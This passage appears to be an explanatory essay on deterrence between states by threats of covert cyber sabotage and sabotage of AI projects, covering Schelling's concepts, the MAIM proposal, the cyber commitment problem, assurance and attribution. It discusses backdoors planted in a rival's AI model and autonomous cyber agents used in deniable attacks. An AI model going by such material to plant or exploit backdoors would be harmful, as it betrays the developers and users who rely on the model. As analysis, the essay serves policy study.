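# Deterrence between states by threats of covert cyber and AI sabotage

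## What is deterrence by threat of covert sabotage?

Deterrence by threat of covert sabotage is one state's attempt to dissuade another from an act by letting it believe that the act would bring secret damage to its networks, infrastructure or AI projects. For example, a government might hint that it could black out a rival's power grid if the rival blockades a neighbour, or ruin the training of the rival's most advanced AI model if the rival automates its AI research.

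Most of the vocabulary for such threats comes from Cold War thinking about nuclear weapons, especially from the American economist Thomas Schelling, whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) is still the classic statement.

### The terms

Deterrence means keeping a rival from doing something by making it expect that the act will do it more harm than good. Schelling's chapter *The Art of Commitment* distinguishes this from compellence, a threat meant to make the rival do something. Much of the difference lies in who has to move first. A state that deters makes its preparations and waits, ideally indefinitely, while the rival decides whether to cross the line. To compel, a state usually has to start something itself, set a deadline and make clear how much it wants. A demand to stop is simple, but a demand to go back must also specify how far. The distinction matters for AI because the likely targets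 already have AI programmes. Threatening a rival to keep it from opening a new kind of project is deterrence, but threatening it to close a running one is compellence, and by Schelling's reasoning the threatening state will often have to begin the damage and continue until the rival gives way.

A state can threaten to hurt a rival after it acts, which is punishment, or to make the act fail, which is denial. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, uses the language of costs and benefits, in which punishment raises the costs of defiance and denial reduces its benefits. E-International Relations, a website on world politics, traces the distinction to the political scientist Glenn Snyder. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), Snyder set out to combine deterring attacks and defending against them in one theory.

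Either kind of threat must be credible, meaning that the rival believes it. *Refining MAIM*, a 2025 essay in a single-author series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), divides credibility into capability and will. Capability is having the technical means to carry out the threat, and will is the resolve to do so despite the harm to oneself. (MAIM stands for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal to restrain AI projects by threats of sabotage.) Schelling thought intentions were the hardest thing to communicate. States bluff, and they also make sincere threats that they later decide not to carry out.

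Assurance is the rival's belief that the threatener will leave it alone if it complies. In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it implies that the speaker won't shoot if the other man stops. People forget this half of the threat because it usually goes unstated, and because the promise becomes more believable the longer the rival complies and is left alone.

Sabotage is deliberate damage to a rival's systems, while espionage takes information and leaves the systems running. The same foothold in a computer network can serve both purposes, so an intruder in a power company's network may be reading documents or preparing a blackout. Jones (2026), in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*, reported on court records of a campaign that ran for years and used hijacked internet-connected devices against American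 power companies and the Department of Energy, among others. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, point out that states often cannot tell whether an intrusion is for espionage, later disruption, signalling or imminent attack. A foothold alone does not deter any particular action. The intruder must attach a condition to it, and the target must understand that condition.

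In covert sabotage, a state hides its role in an attack, and sometimes hides that there was an attack at all. In an open attack, such as bombing a data centre with its own aircraft, the state's role is evident. Kravetz (2025), in *The Cyber Deterrence Dilemma*, groups cyber operations with the older covert work of intelligence services, as a "third option" between inaction and military force. Secrecy can conflict with making a threat, however. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, observed that the victim has to know which behaviour will bring on the violence and which will keep it away. The threatening state can therefore hide the weapon and later deny having used it, but it has to make sure its rival receives the warning. It might do this through a private word between officials, or by leaving a foothold where the rival's engineers are likely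 to find it.

### Infrastructure and AI projects as targets

A threat against infrastructure, such as the power grid in the opening example, is mostly a threat of punishment. A blackout might slow a mobilisation a little, but it would not sink a blockading fleet. Its main use is to inflict harm that outweighs what the state gains from the blockade. The grid is therefore a hostage. Schelling regarded hostages as the purest form of the power to hurt, because harming them accomplishes nothing directly and matters only through its influence on somebody's choice.

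A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project works mostly by denial, which means convincing the rival that the project will fail and so isn't worth starting. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built their MAIM proposal on this expectation, with rivals sabotaging any state's bid for dominance through AI. The line between denial and punishment is not firm. According to the essay from MIRI, the steps they envisage escalate from hidden interference with one project to attacks on assets unrelated to AI, at which point the threat is one of punishment.

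Denial also makes it easy to confuse threatening sabotage with carrying it out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases are good evidence that states will damage a weapons programme they fear, but weaker evidence that the prospect of damage makes a state hold back. The Allied saboteurs wanted to break Germany's programme and offered no bargain. Schelling called this brute force, which succeeds when a state uses it, and distinguished it from the power to hurt, which works best when held in reserve.

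### When the threat deters

Schaub describes a rival that compares the expected value of defying a threat with the expected value of complying. A simple version of that comparison fits on one line. Let B be the rival's gain from the forbidden act and L its loss from sabotage. Let q be the chance of sabotage if it acts, and r the chance of sabotage even if it refrains. Acting is then worth B − q × L to the rival, and refraining is worth −r × L. The threat deters only if

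(q − r) × L > B

All four quantities are the rival's own estimates. A perfect weapon of which the rival has no inkling leaves q at zero.

It is easy to leave out r, the chance that a rival suffers even if it complies. Kravetz recounts that Henry Kissinger treated deterrence as a combination of power, the will to use it and the aggressor's belief in both, and held that deterrence fails if any of the three is zero. All three go into q, so his account omits r.

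If B = 10 and L = 40, the gap between q and r has to be wider than 0.25. These numbers, and the chances in the table, are invented for illustration.

| What the rival believes | q | r | (q − r) × L | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon works and compliance is fairly safe | 0.5 | 0.05 | 18 | Yes |
| The weapon may not work | 0.3 | 0.05 | 10 | No, it only breaks even |
| The weapon may not work and compliance is less safe | 0.3 | 0.1 | 8 | No |
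| The weapon works, but the threatener may well strike anyway | 0.5 | 0.3 | 8 | No |

In the bottom row, the rival fears the weapon just as much as in the top row, but it still goes ahead because holding back would add too little to its safety.

The threatener must be likely to notice the forbidden act, decide to strike, and strike successfully for q to be high. If the rival puts the chances of these steps at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, q is their product, about 0.5. If the rival doubts the weapon and puts the chance of success at only 0.4, q drops to about 0.3, and the threat that deterred it at 0.5 no longer does. Such doubt is natural with cyber weapons, because a state cannot prove a specific threat without helping the target remove the weakness the weapon depends on (the cyber commitment problem).

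The causes of a higher r are more varied. One is false accusation, where the threatener wrongly concludes that the rival has crossed the line and punishes a state that complied. This is more likely when the forbidden act is harder to observe, and work inside an AI laboratory is much harder to observe than a blockade.

Accidents are another difficulty. Hidden code may go off early or spread to unintended systems, and an ordinary breakdown can have much the same effect on the rival's beliefs. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) described more than a week of failures in the United States that stopped flights nationwide and disrupted banks. Officials found no evidence of malice and blamed the halt to flights on the upgrading of old equipment, but people still wondered whether something larger lay behind the failures. A government under a secret threat would have to consider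 sabotage after every serious failure, and each time it wrongly guessed sabotage, its estimate of r would go up. Yang and Zhang, in *Preventing an AI World War*, an October 2026 opinion piece in the Singapore newspaper *Zaobao*, warn that the United States and China may be unable to tell whether harm they observe was deliberate. Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, is a further difficulty, because a victim that cannot name the attacker can hardly connect the damage with its own conduct.

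A state that expects secrecy to let it get away with sabotage will be more willing to carry out its threat, which raises q, but also more willing to sabotage a rival that has complied, which raises r. Kravetz concludes from declassified cases that sabotage and subversion have rarely escalated into full conflict. The temptation to sabotage a compliant rival looks strongest when the target is an AI project, since a competitor gains from slowing the other side's work whether or not that side has complied.

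Schelling wrote that an enemy who believes an attack is coming in any case has more incentive to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it sooner. In the condition above, r then equals q, so the left side is zero and no loss, however terrible, will deter. If acting would make the rival safer, say by disabling the threatener first, q falls below r and the threat becomes a reason to act. Schaub gives a related case from 1962, when Khrushchev put nuclear missiles in Cuba to deter an American attempt at regime change that he believed was pending. Schaub counts this as the damaging error of trying to deter an adversary who was not inclined to act, which can provoke that adversary instead.

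The condition also shows that sabotage must be more likely to succeed to deter by denial than by punishment. Suppose that sabotage makes a project fail and does nothing else. The rival then loses the gain B and whatever it spent on the attempt, C, so L = B + C. Even with r at zero, q has to exceed B / (B + C). If B is 10 and C is 5, the rival must think failure more than two-thirds likely before it gives up. If C is close to zero, it must think failure almost certain. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote a similar objection from Iskander Rehman of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues, who argue that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a rival that races on, because the rival would have to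 spend heavily on protection.

Punishment does not have this limit. A long blackout can hurt the rival far more than a blockade would benefit it, so a modest q may be enough to deter. But the rival may wonder whether the threatener would go that far.

States do not make this calculation, at least not with numbers. The MIRI essay suggests that a cautious government might hold back even when the expected value favours acting, because it fears losing a huge investment or starting a fight. It also suggests that fear of a rival's superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could lead leaders to take risks they would normally refuse. A very large B in the condition represents this second fear.

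### The contrast with nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence meets the condition more easily in nearly every respect. A state can test a missile openly, and the rival learns that the weapon works without learning how to stop it. Booth and Reddie contrast this with cyber capabilities, where a public demonstration can weaken the threat by prompting the target to patch its systems. The loss from a nuclear strike is also so great that even a small chance of it can deter. If B is still 10 and L is 10,000, again as an illustration, a gap between q and r of just over one in a thousand meets the condition.

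Nuclear threats and threats of covert sabotage also differ in assurance, though this difference gets less attention. Nobody can explode a nuclear weapon over a city unnoticed, so a rival that has complied and sees no explosion knows that the threatener has held back. Under a threat of covert sabotage, a rival that notices no attack can't be as sure. If its AI model comes out of training worse than expected, the threatener may have sabotaged it.

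The weak point of a nuclear threat is the state's willingness to carry it out. Schelling reported hearing Frenchmen doubt that the United States would ever launch missiles on behalf of France, given the retaliation that would follow. Covert sabotage is roughly the opposite, because a rival can easily believe that a state would do it but has more reason to doubt that it could.

In Tantalus, a wargame built by Booth and Reddie, players choose an action, hear the other players' threats, and may then change their minds. Over 394 games with 1,090 players, threats could stop a planned cyber operation about as well as a planned conventional attack. Threats to retaliate with cyber operations changed fewer minds than nuclear threats did. Booth and Reddie infer that the players did not doubt the capability but saw the threat differently. In the terms used here, that sounds more like a small L than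 a low q. They also caution that players in a game may not behave as governments would.

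## How can a state threaten with a weapon it must keep secret?

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union drove nuclear missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés and let American satellites photograph its missile bases. Like missile tests, these displays revealed little that would help a rival counter the weapons. A state with secret access to a rival's power grid can't reveal it in the same way without helping the rival remove it. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) call this difficulty the cyber commitment problem.

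### The cyber commitment problem

A cyber weapon exploits a weakness that the target has overlooked, such as a flaw in its software or an employee who will give a password to a stranger. The target will believe in the weapon only if the threat is detailed enough to show that serious harm is possible. But the same details show the target's engineers where to look, and once they patch the flaw or rearrange the network, the weapon no longer works. Cyber operations are therefore, in Gartzke and Lindsay's words, "far better suited for winning than warning". *Swaggering in Cyberspace* (Neuman and Poznansky, 2016) gives the example of a threat to attack the floodgates of a particular dam, which can be expected to lead the dam's operators to harden the controls or disconnect them from the internet.

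Revealing a secret weapon creates a commitment problem because the target cannot credibly promise to stay vulnerable to it. Before Pearl Harbor, Japan could not reveal that it could strike the American fleet there, because the United States could not credibly promise to leave the fleet where it was. Gartzke and Lindsay regard cyber operations as an extreme case of this older problem. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched against it within weeks of its discovery. Previously unknown software flaws sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars on the grey market and are worth almost nothing once public.

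To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the weapon exists and an 80% chance that such a weapon would work while it stays secret. The rival would then put the chance that the state has a working weapon at 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%.

| What the threatener does | Rival's belief that the weapon exists | Chance that it works | Threat as the rival feels it |
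|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the weapon secret | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Discloses it in full | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Demonstrates it on another target | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

A secret weapon has a 0.8 chance of success in an attack, but it counts for only 0.24 as a threat because the target is unsure that it exists. A demonstration lowers the chance of success but more than doubles the value of the threat. Demonstrating the weapon remains better than silence unless the chance of success falls below about 0.27. Full disclosure removes all doubt about the weapon but still leaves the threatener worse off than silence.

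Whether 0.54 is enough depends on the rest of the rival's calculation. The rival in the earlier example gains 10 by acting, loses 40 if sabotaged, and sees a 0.05 chance of sabotage even if it complies. It also sees a 0.9 chance that the threatener notices the act and a 0.8 chance that the threatener then decides to strike. With the demonstrated weapon, the chance of sabotage if the rival acts is about 0.39. Acting therefore adds an expected loss of (0.39 − 0.05) × 40, or 13.6, which is more than the gain of 10, so the threat deters. With the secret weapon, the chance is about 0.17 and the added expected loss is less than 5, so the threat does not deter.

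### Ways round the problem

The easiest way to threaten with a weapon while keeping it secret is to leave out the details. When Gartzke and Lindsay wrote, American policy was to answer cyberattacks "in a manner and at a time and place of our choosing". They doubt that such vagueness deters by itself, because a state with no weapon can use the same words. If only 30 of every 100 states that made such a threat had the weapon, hearing the threat would leave a rival believing there was a 30% chance that the state had it. States without the weapon benefit because rivals can't distinguish them from states that have it. Gartzke and Lindsay think the American wording works by leaving open a response with other forces, which the rival can see. A general threat from a strong military power may therefore be quite credible, but the hidden weapon then adds little to that credibility.

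A state's reputation can make a rival more likely to believe its threat without revealing any particular flaw in the rival's systems. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, the United States probably gained some of this reputation when Stuxnet came to light and when Edward Snowden leaked documents from the National Security Agency, its signals intelligence service. A reputation for skill may discourage serious attacks in general and make potential adversaries a little paranoid. But American officials had wanted neither disclosure, and many condemned both because they exposed methods that had taken years to develop. Their reaction suggests that reputation is not an easy solution. A rival may also know that a state is good at sabotage without knowing which acts would provoke it, and governments add to this uncertainty by habitually refusing to confirm or deny their operations.

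A deliberate demonstration on some other target looks much better in the table, but its two favourable numbers, for belief and the chance of success, are hard to achieve together. Neuman and Poznansky quote Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, as saying that a cyber tool often has to be "handcrafted" for its specific target. If he is right, attacking one system reveals little about a weapon made for another, which would keep the chance of success near 0.6 or higher. But the demonstration would also do little to prove that the other weapon exists or works. A state that blacks out a third country's city has shown that it has capable engineers and is willing to use them, but not that it has access to this rival's grid. Belief might then rise only to 0.5, not 0.9. War on the Rocks' *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* reports that sceptics of cyber coercion also consider cyber effects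 unpredictable and hard to produce on a given target at the right time, which would make one success weak evidence that the next attack will work.

In *Overcoming the Cyber Weapons Paradox*, Goines (2017) discusses a call from the commander of US Cyber Command for "loud" cyber weapons, which a victim could easily discover and trace to the United States. Goines argues that using them would show which assets the United States will defend, confirm abilities that adversaries only suspect, and make later threats more believable. He also recognizes that open use can make a weapon useless and that the damage may spread. Military and intelligence agencies plan their operations separately, so one agency might reveal a flaw that another depends on. He proposes a standing process in which agencies compare the flaws they hold and set priorities before anyone uses one. That would prevent some damaging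 mistakes, but it would not keep a flaw usable any longer after its first loud use. A state that uses such a weapon also gives up the deniability that made sabotage attractive.

Neuman and Poznansky propose a quieter method, which they call burning a vulnerability. Without attacking anything, the threatening state privately sends the rival's leaders its demand and the details of a real flaw in their systems, perhaps with the location of code already planted there. The rival can patch that flaw, but it now has reason to fear others it hasn't heard about. Giving up a valuable weapon also signals resolve, and a state can show how much it cares about the dispute by choosing which weapon to give up. Because the message is private, the rival's leaders can back down without public humiliation.

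Privately revealing one weapon avoids the commitment problem only if the state has several and repairing one leaves the others usable. Suppose the rival sees a 0.3 chance that a second weapon exists, and that such a weapon would work with chance 0.8. If the private message raises the first figure to 0.7, the rival's estimated chance of facing a working second weapon rises from 0.24 to 0.56. But if both weapons used the same way into the network, the repair might cut the second one's chance of working to 0.3. The rival's estimate would then be 0.21, slightly lower than before the message. Neuman and Poznansky acknowledge this risk and think careful tailoring can reduce it. They also warn that the rival may misread the message, and that cyber threats can win only modest concessions, since the United States would not give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout. It is harder to explain how the rival can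 tell a state with ten weapons from a desperate one that has just revealed its last. Neuman and Poznansky answer that only a state with a large arsenal can spare a weapon, which is plausible in a routine dispute but less so when the stakes are very high.

A threatener can also keep many footholds in the same network. If the rival's search has a 0.7 chance of finding each foothold, a single one has a 0.3 chance of surviving. With five footholds that the rival has to find separately, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. The advantage disappears if all five depend on the same stolen password, because engineers who find one have found them all. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that the commitment problem is not absolute if the threatener has several open pathways, or implants in hardware that is hard to reach. The threatener could then reveal that it was inside and press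 for concessions before the rival cleaned its systems. They expect such opportunities to be brief, and note that the rival can go back on its concessions once the danger has passed.

Ransomware criminals who lock a company's computers tell the victim exactly what they have done, and the threat still works when paying costs less than investigating or reinstalling the system. A state can likewise disclose a weapon and still make a credible threat when the repair is slow or expensive.

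### When states conceal and when they reveal

The same is true beyond computers. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes "clandestine capabilities", which are military abilities that may stop working altogether if an adversary learns of them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines and kept this secret, fearing that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, who did make them quieter, and the United States needed years to recover some of its lost tracking ability.

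Green and Long suggest that governments deciding whether to reveal a capability ask whether they have a substitute for it and how easily the adversary could counter it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet military command. Secrecy was the obvious choice because the programme was valuable in war and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. But after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The ability to intercept them was hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures.

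Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, developed this into a theory of long peacetime rivalries. States are more likely to signal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when the adversary's ability to respond is in doubt. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, describes the article as a challenge to earlier scholarship that concentrated on crises and wars, when secrecy is most valuable. Over decades of competition, impressing allies and rivals can be worth some loss on the battlefield. The article draws its case from American anti-submarine warfare in the Cold War, and Holmes complains that it offers too little guidance on what governments should reveal now. He adds that a secret weapon may perform badly when it is needed if nobody may practise with it under realistic conditions, which would lower the 0.8 in the example above.

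Holmes advises showing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical data. There is some evidence that this can work for a time. Green and Long recount that in the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them misleading information about how they worked. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a working Soviet countermeasure. It is much less clear whether the partial disclosure deterred the Soviets from anything, and Green and Long say only that it may have.

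The theory grew out of submarines and radio procedures and fits software awkwardly, because a navy may need years to make its submarines quieter, whereas a company can sometimes install a patch in days. By Green and Long's two tests, a state should therefore hide a single software flaw, like CANOPY WING. A foothold in old grid equipment that its owner would need years to replace is a better candidate for revealing. A threat against an AI company with skilled engineers and modern systems is probably a poor candidate, at least if it depends on ordinary network access.

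Secrecy also causes trouble inside the threatening government, because very few officials know the full range of its clandestine capabilities. Even in classified war games, players may be told only to assume that a secret weapon works, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust". A diplomat in the same position would be delivering a threat without knowing what weapon was behind it.

### Can a rival that complies expect to be left alone?

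If the threat succeeds and the rival holds back, the rival will want to know that the intruder has left its networks, but it has no good way of finding out. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a hidden foothold remains, and that a search would find an existing foothold 40 per cent of the time. A search that finds nothing would lower its estimate only to 37.5 per cent. The threatening state could reveal the foothold and remove it, but this would give away the technique, and the rival still couldn't tell whether there was another.

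The threatener also has good reasons to keep its foothold, which may supply intelligence and would be hard to rebuild. Above all, the rival may have complied only because of the foothold. Gartzke and Lindsay's point about rivals taking back concessions once the danger has passed applies here too. A threatener that expects this will want to keep its access for as long as it wants the bargain to last, but then the rival never gets the safety it was supposed to receive in return.

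In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) gives a general account of this half of a threat, based on attempts to make South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran give up nuclear weapons programmes. He describes an assurance dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to make its threat more credible make its promise of restraint less credible. In the example above, the demonstrated weapon deterred because the rival saw a 0.39 chance of sabotage if it acted and a 0.05 chance if it complied. If the demonstration also persuades the rival that the threatener strikes whenever it likes, and the second chance rises to 0.2, the extra expected loss from acting falls to (0.39 − 0.2) × 40, or 7.6. The rival gains 10 by acting, so the threat fails.

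Pauly gives several reasons why a target may expect punishment even after giving in, and hidden access makes each of them worse:

- The threatener may have other demands. A foothold in a grid can back any demand at all, so a rival that gives way on one issue has no assurance about the next.
- Other states may be threatening the same target. A rival that has satisfied one of them can still suffer sabotage by another, and it may not be able to tell their intrusions apart.
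- By conceding, the target may reveal information that invites more threats. A government that opens an AI laboratory to inspectors to prove that it has stopped has also shown them what to sabotage.

He finds that states can ease these fears by attaching a separate punishment to each demand, by showing that they control anyone else who might spoil the bargain, and by telling the target what they already know about its misconduct, so that the target gives away nothing new by admitting it. The last method is hard to combine with covert access, because a state that lists what it knows about a rival's secret AI project reveals roughly where its spies or malware must be.

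The historical evidence for Pauly's view is suggestive. He cites counts in which American threats succeeded between 18 and 31 per cent of the time, a low rate for so powerful a state. These figures alone don't show that poor assurance was to blame, since excessive demands or unconvincing threats would also cause failures. Iran provides stronger evidence. In 2003, fear of an American attack led it to scale back its nuclear weapons work, even though no one had tried to assure it. But it complied only partly, moving the remaining work underground and into forms it could more easily deny. By Pauly's account, Iran negotiated seriously only after the threat of an Israeli strike had become less credible. If only the strength of the threat mattered, Iran should have negotiated seriously while that threat was more credible.

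These cases involved sanctions and military force, where a target can usually see whether the punishment has stopped. Applying the theory to hidden access goes beyond these cases, but assurances are probably even less credible there, since a government that doubts a public promise to lift sanctions has more reason to doubt a promise about something it can't observe. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* attributes the credibility of such promises to power and a reputation for restraint. A state that secretly refrains from sabotage does little to build that reputation, because nobody sees its restraint.

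But assurance doesn't have to be perfect. Pauly stresses that every concession is a bet and that targets accept more risk when the threatened punishment is severe. He also thinks deterrence is somewhat more reassuring than compellence, because the threatener has not yet done anything. Prepositioned access, a foothold kept for possible later disruption, weakens that advantage. A rival that discovers an intruder in its grid, as in the Chinese campaign known as Volt Typhoon, will feel that the threatener has already acted against it.

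### A backdoor in a rival's AI model

The weapon might also be a backdoor in an AI model, a hidden flaw that makes the model misbehave when it receives a signal chosen by whoever planted it. Suppose a state has planted one in a rival's most advanced model and wants to use it as a threat. If the state says nothing, the rival has no reason to hold back. If it reveals the signal, the rival can test it, block it and start repairing the model, so the state faces the commitment problem again. Hinting only that something is wrong keeps the signal secret but may still prompt the rival to search for the flaw or retrain the model.

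Unlike patching, retraining may be very expensive, so a state that discloses a backdoor may set the rival back by months even though it loses the weapon. This is a poor basis for deterrence, because making the threat already inflicts the punishment and leaves the state with nothing to withhold if the rival complies. Retraining also may not remove the flaw if it lies in data that the rival uses again.

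The hint might work even if there is no backdoor, because a rival that can't rule one out may distrust a sound model and keep it away from important work. A small doubt could be enough. Suppose the rival would lose 200 if a backdoor were triggered and 30 by retraining, and that retraining would certainly remove the flaw. If it weighs only these losses, it should retrain once it thinks a backdoor is more than 15 per cent likely. These numbers are again only illustrative, but a government that plans to entrust its defences or research to one model would have a lot to lose from a hidden flaw.

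Gartzke and Lindsay write that false alarms, whether from faulty detection or deliberate deception, could lead a state to believe wrongly that an adversary had penetrated its computer networks, and that the adversary could exploit the mistake as a bluff. They present this as a logical possibility in a nuclear crisis and give no case in which it happened. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* makes a related point about weapons in general, that partial disclosure can lead a competitor to spend money on countermeasures against something it only partly understands. Applying either argument to AI models is an inference. Confirming it would take direct evidence, such as an experiment in which developers received a false warning about a sound model and then had to decide whether to use it.

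The effect may also be weaker than it first appears. Hints are easy to make, and every rival has an interest in casting doubt on a successful model. A developer that knows this may dismiss an unsupported hint, just as a government may dismiss a vague cyber threat. A developer in a close race may also accept a small risk of a backdoor to avoid months of delay.

Even a strong effect would not necessarily deter. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the sabotage in their proposal as preventive, and distrust might be useful for that purpose, since a model that nobody dares to use gives little advantage. For a threat to deter, however, the distrust must depend on what the rival does. The rival would have to believe that its model will stay sound if it complies. The threatener has no obvious way to persuade it, because a promise that there is no backdoor, or that the threatener will never use the one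 it planted, comes from the same state that gave the hint. The doubt then harms the rival whether or not it complies.

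## Does the threat work if nobody can prove who carried it out?

Anonymity can embolden a saboteur because the victim may not know whom to punish. It can also weaken the saboteur's threat, because the victim may not know what it is supposed to stop doing.

### Attack, culprit and responsible state

A victim has to work out whether it suffered an attack or a fault, which machines and people caused it, and which state is responsible for them. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes cases in which investigators got this wrong. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be breaking into its voter database, but the party's Michigan branch had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack. Iran mistook an attack for a fault when it blamed the centrifuge failures caused by Stuxnet on bad parts and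 bad engineering.

In 1998 three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible action against Iraq. The intrusions came through Abu Dhabi. Investigators suspected Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi.

Tracing an attack to a computer may not reveal which state was responsible. Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, points out that investigators must also show who was sitting at the computer and who gave the orders. In 2009 researchers uncovered GhostNet, an infiltration of government and commercial networks around the world that originated in China. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) recount in a draft of their paper that the researchers thought the Chinese government a likely culprit but could not rule out criminals, patriotic hackers acting alone, or another state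 working from inside China to mislead them.

### How investigators build a case

The technical evidence includes the systems the intruder chose, the location of the servers, and the language and style of the code. Intelligence services can add intercepted messages and reports from agents, which may lead to the people who gave the order. Political evidence concerns who had a reason to attack at that moment. In a 2015 study that both Blagden and Baliga's group discuss, Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of probability and political judgement as well as forensics.

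Network traffic and intercepted conversations have different weaknesses as evidence. An attacker can easily route its traffic through another country's computers, but planting a false conversation in an intelligence service's intercepts is much harder. But a government can seldom publish an intercept without revealing to the rival which channel it listens to. The government may therefore be nearly certain who attacked it and still have little evidence that it can show to anyone else.

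Attribution has improved in some ways. The US Defense Department invested heavily in forensics, and in 2012 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned attackers that the United States could locate them. Private companies also help with the technical work, although the Stimson Center (2025) notes that only governments can impose sanctions or retaliate diplomatically. When Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses, American authorities still identified Russia as the source. Blagden nonetheless doubts that any technical advance will make every attack traceable.

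AI could help attackers hide and help defenders trace them. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, expect generative AI to make it easier to hide attacks and mislead victims about their own performance. A program's style will probably become a weaker clue to who wrote it once an AI model can imitate any programmer. If an attack is carried out by an autonomous cyber agent, meaning an AI system that plans and carries out operations with little human direction, the government that runs the agent could say, perhaps truthfully, that nobody ordered the attack. Defenders can use AI to compare more code and network records than human analysts could read. This should help them find intrusions and the machines involved, but will probably help less in showing who gave the order. Except for what Vićić and colleagues expect, these are inferences from how investigators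 work, not measured effects.

### A worked example

Suppose a data centre's cooling fails and ruins a large AI training run. Before seeing any evidence, the government assigns a probability of 0.5 to sabotage by state A, 0.3 to sabotage by state B and 0.2 to an accident. Investigators then find traces of a hacking tool that A has used before. They judge that such traces are four times as likely if A was responsible as they would be if B was responsible or the failure was an accident.

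The government updates its beliefs by multiplying each starting probability by the relative likelihood of the evidence, then dividing each result by their total. A's figure is 0.5 × 4 = 2, while B's stays at 0.3 and the accident's at 0.2, so the probability that A did it is 2 / 2.5, or 0.80. But if B can forge the traces equally well, the traces are also four times as likely if B did it. B's figure then rises to 1.2, and the probability that A did it falls to 2 / 3.4, or 0.59.

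| Explanation | Before the evidence | The traces point to A | B can forge the traces equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| State B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Accident | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Once B can forge the traces, they no longer help to distinguish A from B, and the odds between the two stay at five to three. The traces still count against an accident, so the government becomes surer that somebody attacked it without learning much about who did. If A is guilty, it can also use the possibility of forgery to claim that B framed it.

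### Why one state's aggression encourages others

Baliga and colleagues model this situation as a game between one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and it knows how much it would gain. The defender then receives a signal that either shows nothing unusual or points, with varying strength, to one of the attackers. The defender decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

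Retaliation lowers an attacker's payoff by 1. The defender gains y, where y is between 0 and 1, if it hits the guilty state, and loses 1 − y if it hits an innocent one. It therefore retaliates when it thinks the probability that a state is guilty is above 1 − y. If y is 0.4, it needs to be more than 60 per cent sure. In the example above, it would retaliate against A if the probability of A's guilt was 0.80, but not if it was 0.59.

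An attacker strikes if its gain exceeds the amount by which striking raises its chance of suffering retaliation. This follows from the earlier condition for deterrence, (q − r) × L > B, with the loss L set at 1.

The model's main result is that attackers who have no dealings with one another still affect one another through the defender's suspicions. Suppose the evidence in the data centre had pointed to B instead, again by a factor of four. B's share would be 1.2 / 1.9, or 0.63, which is just enough for retaliation. Now suppose that A starts attacking twice as often, which doubles its starting weight from 0.5 to 1 while the others stay the same. With the same evidence, B's share falls to 1.2 / 2.4, or 0.50, and the defender holds back, so B can attack more freely because A has become more aggressive.

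The spiral has a limit because suspicion depends on how attackers compare with one another. If all of them attack twice as often, none becomes less suspect. But the result is still a reason not to concentrate on the worst offenders. The US Defense Department's 2018 cyber strategy focused on Russia and China, and Baliga and colleagues argue that too narrow a focus encourages other states to attack, which makes attacks by Russia and China harder to attribute. They would direct extra retaliation at the attackers it is most likely to deter, such as those whose attacks are easy to trace.

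"Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution" also extends its model to false flags, in which one attacker poses as another. The best state to imitate is one that attacks often and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against it is convincing. Russia's imitation of North Korea when it hacked the 2018 Winter Olympics fits this, as North Korea was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures. A bad reputation can also protect a state. Outsiders have a reason to work from Chinese computers because China is already widely suspected, and their presence makes China's denials more plausible.

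### When better detection weakens deterrence

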